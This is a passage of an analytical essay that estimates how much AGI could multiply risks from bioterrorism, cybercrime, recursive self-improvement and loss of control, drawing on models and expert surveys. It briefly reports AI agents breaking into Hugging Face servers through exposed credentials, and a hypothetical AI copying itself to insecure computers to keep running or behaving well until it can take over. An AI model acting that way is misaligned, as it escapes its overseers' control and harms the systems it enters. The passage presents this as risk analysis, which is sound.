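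The number of people able to act rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that most of the newly able people are less likely to try than those who were already able. A simpler example with invented numbers gives the same multipliers. Suppose 100 people are able to do something harmful and each has a 1% chance of trying, so we expect one attempt. If AI makes another 1,000 people able, each with a 0.6% chance of trying, we expect six more attempts, for a total of seven. Treating the growth in the number of able people as the growth in risk would overestimate the risk by more than half.

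The elevenfold rise comes largely from Righetti's scenario. The scenario begins with a group whose success rate goes from about 1% to 11%, so the model could hardly have given a much smaller increase in the number of people able to succeed. The model then estimates how much of that increase would lead to deaths. It does not test whether AI can produce the initial gain. The randomised trial of mid-2025 models found no such gain among novices, though it was too small to rule one out.

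Much of the uncertainty is common to the columns with and without AI, so the heavy overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that AI could leave the risk unchanged. In both columns, Righetti uses the same estimates of how likely an attempt is to cause an epidemic and how many people it would kill, so these cancel when we divide one column by the other. The low end of the range for deaths rises about eightfold and the high end about ninefold. Within his model, the multiplier is therefore much less uncertain than the number of deaths, though it still depends on his guesses about who would become able and willing to make an attempt.

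The number of deaths is especially uncertain because a few enormous epidemics dominate the average. Most of the sources Righetti consulted imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. His headline figures are medians of 100,000 simulations, so they do not equal the product of his central inputs. A strict calculation of expected harm would use the mean, which the worst results would pull above the median.

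In Righetti's model, when two factors rise together, adding up their separate effects would badly underestimate the risk. If he raises only the science graduates' technical success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If he raises only the share of them who would try, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. He thinks this combination is plausible because an attack that is easier to carry out may attract more people. For the same reason, he had already doubled the less-trained groups' willingness to try in the main scenario.

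In a second scenario, AI or other tools gain a further capability that would make an epidemic worse. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill four times as many people. Expected deaths reach about 50,000 a year (3,000 to 984,000), or 25 times the baseline. The tenfold figure lies between his two scenarios, and the choice of scenario affects the multiplier more than almost anything else in the model. A system that matched people at most cognitive work might well have all three capabilities. If it did, and nobody added safeguards, this risk would increase more than tenfold.

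Six experts and five superforecasters (people with no special knowledge of the subject but a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians imply a fourfold increase in deaths in the main scenario. The six experts expected a smaller effect from AI and more deaths at baseline. Their medians were 5,000 deaths without the AI capabilities (58 to 237,000) and 7,000 with them (500 to 550,000), a multiplier of 1.4. Because the six disagree so much, the two medians may come from different people, so the multiplier of 1.4 may not match any one expert's view. The same experts estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic would triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

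All eleven reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. Their uncertainty was also greater for questions closer to actual harm. The range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of able people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for deaths.

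### A larger survey, and a capability that arrived early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, none of whom had seen Righetti's estimates. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained various capabilities.

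In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. That rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task, and the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25%, about four times the baseline. That is less than Righetti's multiplier of seven, although the imagined capability is much greater. One reason may be that the survey covered every kind of human-caused epidemic. If the baseline includes some causes that AI would not affect much, the total risk rises by a smaller multiple. The survey also counted only epidemics above 100,000 deaths,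 whereas Righetti's threshold was 10,000.

The experts then supposed that companies kept the leading models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and that the law required firms selling synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. By this estimate, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added and reduce the multiplier from about 4.2 to 1.3. The multiplier may therefore depend on decisions by companies and legislatures.

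That is a forecast of how well the safeguards would work, and nobody has tested them together at this scale. It also assumes that the most capable models stay proprietary. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months in biology, as they have on cyber tasks, the first safeguard would not work for long, though checks on the sale of genetic material would still apply.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

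If the experts' conditional estimate was right, the yearly chance is now 1.5%, and much of the increase they described has already happened. A tenfold rise from their original baseline of 0.3% would bring it to 3%, only double the current level. A person who expects AGI to bring "ten times today's risk" would then have to expect a yearly chance of 15%.

The early result can also be a reason to doubt the conditional estimate. Experts who thought that AI would not pass the test until the 2030s may have imagined that a system able to pass it would be far more capable in other ways than o3 was. If so, the 1.5% describes the risk from a more capable system that did not yet exist, and o3's score should raise the estimate by less than the survey suggests. The randomised trial, which used models of about the same generation, gives some support to this reading. The survey's forecasts of dates were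 also poor, which is a reason to be cautious about its probabilities, though people can misjudge the speed of AI research and still understand biology.

### Nine models of cybercrime

Cybercrime happens every day, so researchers can estimate its baseline from actual events. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from simple phishing to espionage by the best-resourced states. In the one it explains in full, criminal groups break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and lock their data, and demand a ransom.

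They estimate that without AI, 10 such groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom. Multiplying these figures gives an expected cost of about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at the nine steps where an attack can fail. Murray and colleagues put each chance at between 50% and 90%. This modifies the point about ceilings, because although AI could at most double the chance of success at any one step, making every step certain would raise the overall chance almost sixteenfold.

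Murray and colleagues considered two levels of AI. The lower is the best available in late 2025, represented by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and an OpenAI coding system on the other. The higher is a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. Nine human experts gave estimates for the ransomware model, discussed them and revised them. The other models required thousands of estimates, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model for comparison. The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values, with 90% ranges for the losses.

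| Ransomware against smaller companies | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Expected losses per year | $102 million | $103 million ($8.8 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The fair comparison in the last row is between the two AI levels, where the most likely loss rises 1.9 times, though the ranges are so wide that the real increase could be much larger or smaller. The $102 million is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because it is a simple product of central guesses and they are the peaks of simulated distributions. Those distributions have long tails of very large losses, so their peaks lie well below their averages. The row therefore doesn't show that the AI of late 2025 made almost no difference.

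For the same ransomware model, the human experts estimated much larger increases than the simulated experts did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of success at each step. They disagreed about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage, for which the simulated experts' values were sometimes 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed most with each other about these quantities. Whether AI would multiply this risk by about two or by more than ten therefore depends on whose guesses about attackers' behaviour we accept. The two benchmarks don't settle this because they don't measure how many people will choose to commit these crimes.

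The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models and lowered them in the other two, which covered espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that these AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of the largest losses and lowered the average. At the higher level of AI, estimated losses were well above those for late 2025. No single factor drove the increase across the models.

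Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond with new tools. Both assumptions probably push the estimates up. The "best AI of late 2025" is now out of date. The models that AISI tested in 2026 are much better at hacking than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's baseline may already include some of the rise from the lower level to the higher one.

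None of this gives a multiplier for cybercrime as a whole. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The ransomware model covers about 0.02% of that, so even if its losses rose tenfold, the global total would rise by less than 0.2%. The total is also uncertain. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. If AI added $100 billion a year, losses would be 1.2 times as high with the global estimate as the baseline, but seven times as high with the FBI's figure.

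Using the US government's value for a statistical life, Righetti converts the 12,000 additional deaths in his main scenario into about $100 billion a year. By that measure, a sevenfold increase in biological attacks by lone individuals would do about as much additional harm as a 20% increase in cybercrime. The comparison is crude, partly because the cybercrime estimate includes what companies spend on defence, but it shows that a larger multiplier does not necessarily mean more additional harm.

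### How far to trust the estimates

The arithmetic in these studies is easy to check, but the inputs are mostly judgement. The cyber models use some data on ransoms and recovery costs, but attackers don't publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks, so even the baseline success rates are educated guesses. There is less data for biology. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, and if Righetti's higher figure of 1.05% a year is right, we would expect one about every 95 years, which is too long to wait to find out whether the estimate was accurate.

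Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological risk and decided that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical standard. This need not conflict with Righetti's decision to publish numbers. A regulator who wants to penalise a company for exceeding a limit needs a number that can be defended if challenged, but someone deciding whether a danger deserves attention can use a much rougher one if it comes with a range. For judging the tenfold claim, a rough number is useful mainly for seeing which assumptions lead to an answer of three, seven or twenty-five.

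A deeper criticism is that the factors being multiplied affect each other. A critic raised this in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, where members of the SaferAI team explain their cyber models and answer readers. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attack, and if companies lose more money, they will spend more on defence. Governments might step in once the losses become very large. The critic thought that analysts should simply ask experts for the total damage, because experts would take such reactions into account.

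The team conceded that treating the factors as independent was a limitation, and that ignoring reactions over time was probably the model's biggest weakness. They could include the connections between factors, but would then have to ask experts to estimate those too. They defended estimating the parts separately because experts find narrow questions easier, and because experts asked about the total can each imagine a different scenario without saying so. Some older research also found that breaking a question into parts improves estimates, though the team acknowledged that this might not apply to their models. The critic replied that if experts agree about the parts but not the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the analyst's model hides that disagreement.

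The critic's point is serious for the size of the multiplier. Suppose four factors each rise 1.8 times, which multiplies the risk by about ten. If defenders respond by halving the attackers' success rate, the total falls to about five. If the profits instead attract twice as many attackers, it rises to about twenty. These reactions could matter more than the estimates of the separate steps. Asking experts for the total directly might not help, because they would still have to guess the reactions, and readers could no longer see those guesses. The SaferAI team hopes to try both methods and compare the results, but has not yet had the time or money.

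The team models its work on nuclear safety. In 1975, American regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents, known as WASH-1400. Critics attacked its numbers, and in 1979 the regulators partly withdrew their support. Yet the report had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events, not the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such an event. A model can therefore identify the important factors even when its total is unreliable. Criminals, unlike reactors, adapt to the people who study them, so the analogy gives less reason for confidence in models of AI misuse.

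These studies estimate what would happen if AI could do one or two particular things, not the risk from AGI. Most of those things, such as solving every task in two hacking benchmarks, fall far short of matching people at most cognitive work. AGI might raise several factors at once, which would increase the multipliers, but it might also arrive after defenders had spent years preparing for it.

The method also does not suit harms whose baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues say that wholly new kinds of attack would need a different approach, and the SaferAI team is working on a more qualitative analysis for loss of control.

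## What AGI would add, and what would hold the harm down

Apart from any new abilities, AGI would change how people could use AI. A company could run many copies of the same system at once. The copies could work faster than people, work for weeks without supervision, share the same faults, and do AI research. Each of these properties would raise a different factor of expected harm. Slow adoption, better defences and human control over what a system can access would limit the harm.

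### Copies, speed and unsupervised work

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which can then run a great many copies of it. In the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio estimates that a single trained system could do the work of hundreds of thousands of people.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a larger estimate, the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. They assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones. If such systems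 cost 100 times as much, the number would fall to 200,000.

Copies of a model mainly let attackers make more attempts, and only where they are short of labour. With copies, a fraud gang that has ten callers could hold ten thousand conversations. A group trying to make a biological weapon would gain less, because copies can't handle samples or buy equipment, although they could advise more people. Somebody also has to pay for the computing, but that is getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. At those rates, a campaign that costs $9,000 this year would cost between $10 and $1,000 next year.

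Speed also allows more attempts, but its larger effect may be to make each one more likely to succeed. Suppose a company's security team searches its network for intruders once a week. An intruder who needs ten days will be there during at least one search, but one who needs only ten hours has a 94% chance of finishing between searches. Bengio has a similar worry about governments, that companies may release the next leading system before anybody can put guardrails, countermeasures or international agreements in place.

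When an agent runs unsupervised for longer, a failure can continue for longer before somebody stops it. If a person reviews the agent's work every hour, an agent that goes wrong at a random moment continues for half an hour on average. If the person reviews it once a month, it continues for about 15 days, or 720 times as long. If the damage per hour stayed the same, this change alone would multiply the damage from each failure by far more than ten. Companies have a strong reason to accept longer gaps between reviews, because an agent that keeps waiting for approval saves less labour. Automatic monitoring can shorten the gaps if it detects the failure.

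Bengio also describes how a system that needed to keep running to achieve its goals could copy itself to poorly secured computers around the world. Noticing the failure would not be enough then, because people would also have to find every copy.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 100 banks use AI to approve payments, and each bank's system has a 1% chance of failing in any week. On average, one system fails a week. If the banks use different systems that fail independently, the chance that more than ten fail in the same week is less than one in a hundred million. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all 100 have a 1% chance of failing together in any week, which would happen about once every two years on average.

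The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the harm differs. If the remaining banks can cover for up to ten failed ones, independent failures cause little trouble, while a shared failure stops payments altogether. Shared faults therefore raise the damage from the worst events, even when each copy fails as often in tests as before. They also help attackers, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

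A shared fault is easier to repair in one respect, because the developer can correct every copy with one update. That works for a faulty payment system that people can take offline, but it is less useful if the copies do irreversible damage before anybody understands the fault. The hundreds of agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in are an example of copies failing together, although they also influenced one another, so a shared fault was not the only cause.

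### AI that improves AI

AI research differs from other work that copies could do because it produces better AI. Chan and colleagues describe how this could become a loop, using only better software:

1. A company gives AI systems a growing share of its research, which has much the same effect as hiring a larger and faster staff.
2. This staff finds better algorithms, training data and ways to run models on the chips the company already owns.
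3. The company uses the discoveries to build better AI systems and puts them to work on research almost immediately.
4. The better systems do more research than the previous ones, and the cycle repeats.

If the loop compressed years of progress into months or less, Chan and colleagues would call it an intelligence explosion. AI can also help design better chips, but that loop is slower because factories take years to build.

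The first step is well under way. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own figures, and much of research is not coding. OpenAI found that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

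Whether the loop speeds up depends on two opposing effects. Better systems add research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find. If AI does all the research, and the amount of research labour rises in proportion to the quality of the software (A), then:

> growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

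Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will reach ten times its current pace after about 17 months. This is a published derivation of a factor of ten, but it applies to the speed of AI research, not to harm.

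The estimate is also uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends well below 1, to 0.7 and 0.4. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is surprising, because Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Computing power grew over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high, but they also list omissions that could make it too low, such as improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

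### How strong the feedback is now

The calculation with r begins after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's contribution is already enough to keep progress accelerating if companies add no more researchers or chips. In their model, it is enough if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

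> (effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher on the index, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

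The best available estimate is that each extra point a model scores raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. If the true gain was twofold, it would be about 4.4% per point.

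Even with feedback below the threshold, AI could make research considerably faster, though the research would not accelerate indefinitely. At 9%, the feedback is about 60% as strong as the loop requires. An improvement that people make without AI's help then leads to 0.6 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 improvements. At 4.4%, the total is about 1.4.

This helps reconcile the result with a METR report on Anthropic, quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The report relies on private data and Anthropic's own index of ability, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Even if METR is right, AI can cause an acceleration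 without being able to sustain it.

The same post summarises several sceptics' arguments. Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that there is no sign of faster progress yet. METR's report disputes the second point. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their argument is harder to dismiss, because a company can speed up progress for a few years by spending much more, and then run out of money.

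The 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the current figure may be higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What could slow the loop

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. One of his objections, according to an online *Summary* of the paper, is that no process can run faster than its slowest part, so a single bottleneck that AI cannot speed up might stop an explosion.

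How much this matters depends on the size of the remaining step. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a formula for the most research a company could do with unlimited computing if some tasks still required people:

> maximum research capacity = human capacity ÷ (1 − share automated)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The table gives the maximum as a multiple of what people could do alone.

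| Share of research tasks automated | Almost no substitution between tasks (σ near 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, so research capacity can rise at least tenfold before their work becomes the bottleneck. That bottleneck rules out unlimited growth but still allows a large acceleration. Progress would rise by less than research capacity if ideas were becoming harder to find.

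Experiments require computing power, and that may be a tighter limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the loop. Whitfill and Wu used data from four leading AI companies to test whether more research labour could replace computing power, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that their two models gave opposite answers. It could in the basic model, but not in the one that assumed useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. That assumption may be too strict, because researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from very small ones, but nobody has shown what the limits of this method are.

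AI researchers also see computing as the main constraint. Researchers mentioned possible limits in 16 of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including computing in 11 and data in 5. Some who mentioned computing regarded it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why data may limit some abilities much more than others. A model can generate mathematics problems, keep the answers that check out, and train on them, and it can do much the same with code. But in biology, checking an answer often requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas where computers can check the results. If so, the loop would increase hacking ability sooner than the practical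 laboratory skills that a biological attack requires.

Large training runs can also take three months or more, which would allow only about four new generations a year however quickly researchers had ideas. Companies can partly get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model. The explosion could also end early. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each reach their limits well before intelligence itself does.

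One reply to all these objections is that rapid change doesn't require the loop. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. According to a forum post about the paper, Forethought's researchers expect about a century of technological progress in a decade even if computing stops growing and AI doesn't improve itself. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because people would still have to run experiments, obtain specialised materials and comply with regulations.

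AI speeding up AI research would affect expected harm mostly through timing. Safeguards against biological misuse might greatly reduce the risk that AI adds, but only if they are ready before AI gains the dangerous ability. Faster research could bring that ability years earlier without speeding up the safeguards as much. People who take less part in research may also lose the skill to notice when a model has gone wrong, and a model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successors.

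### Slow adoption and limited power

The best-known case for expecting gradual change is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

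If harm depends on how much AI is used, slow adoption slows the harm. If the number of important decisions that institutions leave to AI grows by 20% a year, it will take about 13 years to grow tenfold, and people can correct many failures in that time. If the number doubles every year, it will take a little over three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or use it to steal passwords. Making the model refuse would also block honest users, so much of the protection has to come from other defenses, such as spam filters, secure logins and banks that delay suspicious payments. By the same reasoning, a company can guard against an AI agent's mistakes by limiting its permissions, keeping records and requiring a person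 to approve irreversible actions.

They apply this to loss of control as well, arguing that a system that took instructions dangerously literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This is little reassurance about the kind of system MIRI fears, which behaves well until it can take over. The argument also assumes that systems have only the power people choose to give them.

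### Attack and defence as both sides invest

The risk may change even if attackers and defenders both use more AI. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, when two small armies face each other across a long border, the attacker can go through a gap, but once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

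Software has gaps too. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then exploit only the flaws that they find and defenders miss.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

From the first row to the second, better tools make the program less secure, even though both sides have them. After that, defenders find so many flaws that attackers have little left to use. This improvement depends on defenders installing the repairs. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but defenders fix only 60% of those they find, attackers can use about 40 flaws, which is worse than any row of the table. A company that adopts AI slowly may therefore be safer from its own AI's mistakes but more exposed to other people's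 attacks.

Real attackers and defenders also don't search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. A software company that gets the model a few months before criminals can fix flaws the criminals would have found.

Biology fits this picture less well. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. More investment still helps defenders, for example through early detection and stocks of protective equipment. But defenders can't fix the human body's weaknesses with a software update, so there is less reason to expect them to catch up quickly.

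### How the brakes performed in 2026

Business surveys support the claim that adoption is slow, at least the kind of adoption that changes a firm's results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Many of these firms may have been using AI without noticing any effect, but the survey suggests that few had reorganised their work around it, which is the slow stage that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

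AI companies are the exception. If Anthropic's figures are right, the share of its code written by hand fell from nearly all to less than a fifth in about 16 months. It didn't need any outside customer, regulator or supplier to agree. The automated research loop can therefore run inside an AI company even if the rest of the economy has barely adopted its systems. Public opposition may slow the loop by limiting computing power. In the United States, local resistance stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

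Control over the leading models gives defenders a little time. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI that puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. That figure describes general ability, and the gap for hacking may differ. In four months, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete grows about 1.8-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February. A large software company can find and repair many flaws in that time, but replacing a hospital's old equipment or building up a country's vaccine production takes far longer.

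The same short gap helps prevent one company or state from gaining overwhelming power, because rivals soon have something similar. An intelligence explosion could change this. If progress at the leading company became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. Competitors might speed up too, but a company that kept its best systems secret could be far ahead before anyone outside knew.

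The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest case for *AI as Normal Technology* because the agents acted on another company's servers, where nobody had decided to deploy them. Chan and colleagues also cite 2026 incident reports from Anthropic and AISI about agents' behaviour during cyber tests. Companies test their most capable systems before release, often with fewer safeguards, so some of the danger comes before customers and regulators would normally look for problems.

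Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that OpenAI did give the agents power, through its setup and weak supervision. The incident therefore supports their point that safety depends on a model's surroundings as much as on the model itself. But it weakens the idea that people hand over power through a series of careful decisions, because the agents got much of their power by finding exposed credentials.

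### Which risks the brakes would limit

Biased decisions, lost privacy and ordinary errors in automated services should be the easiest harms to limit. They grow with adoption, and each institution can test a system, restrict it or stop using it. The main exception is a model that many institutions share, since its failures would occur at many of them at once. A tenfold increase in these risks would probably take years of wider use, even if somebody built AGI tomorrow.

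For cybercrime, the outcome depends on the victim. Large software companies can use the best models early and repair flaws quickly, so they may eventually be safer. Small firms, hospitals and local governments often run old systems and repair them slowly, so they may spend much longer in the stage that favours attackers. Cheap copies make this worse because they let criminals attack targets that were once not worth the effort.

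Slow business adoption offers almost no protection against biological attacks, since a few people with a downloaded model would be enough to carry one out. The difficulty of laboratory work and checks on the sale of genetic material both slow attackers down, and both would remain after AGI arrived. If AI could guide novices through the laboratory work, protection would have to come from restricted supplies and from public health measures that take years to prepare.

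Competition limits the concentration of power as long as rivals stay close to the leading company and institutions can see what it is doing. Secret use of AGI inside a company or government weakens both conditions. The problem could get worse if courts and legislatures are slow to adopt it.

The limits on harm are least dependable for loss of control. Developers give their newest agents access to computers and research tools long before the public adopts them, and automating research gives companies a reason to supervise less. Limited adoption would still help if a system escaped, because the system could operate fewer factories, banks and weapons through software. But that protection weakens as institutions connect more of these to AI, so it will be weaker by the time a system is capable enough to exploit those connections.

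## The probabilities experts give for catastrophe

No test shows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the probabilities come from people who study the subject. Their estimates range from near certainty to one in a million. They also differ in what they count as a catastrophe and over what period. One survey includes a $100 billion loss, while another asks about human extinction, and the periods run from five years to a century or more. Most of the figures describe how large the risk is rather than how much AGI would add to it.

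### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show the panel how everybody answered and why, and the experts can change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and seeing the reasons can clear up disagreements that arose only because people read a question differently.

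The 272 experts came from 37 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

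The panel's average probability of catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems able to cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the average.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
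| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with safeguards. Safeguards roughly halved the probability of the risks in the table. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the safeguards in a single sentence, so the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

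### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

In their paper, Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities of catastrophe as averages of what experts believe. The wording on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. There, 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, which makes the figures sound like properties of the risks.

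The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy. At the value of a life that Righetti used, $100 billion corresponds to about 12,000 deaths, so the threshold for deaths is some 80 times as high as the one for money. If cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, a 5% increase caused by AI would add more than $100 billion over five years. An expert who added up losses in this way could reasonably put the probability well above the average of 21%, while one who thought only of deaths might put it far below.

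In a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

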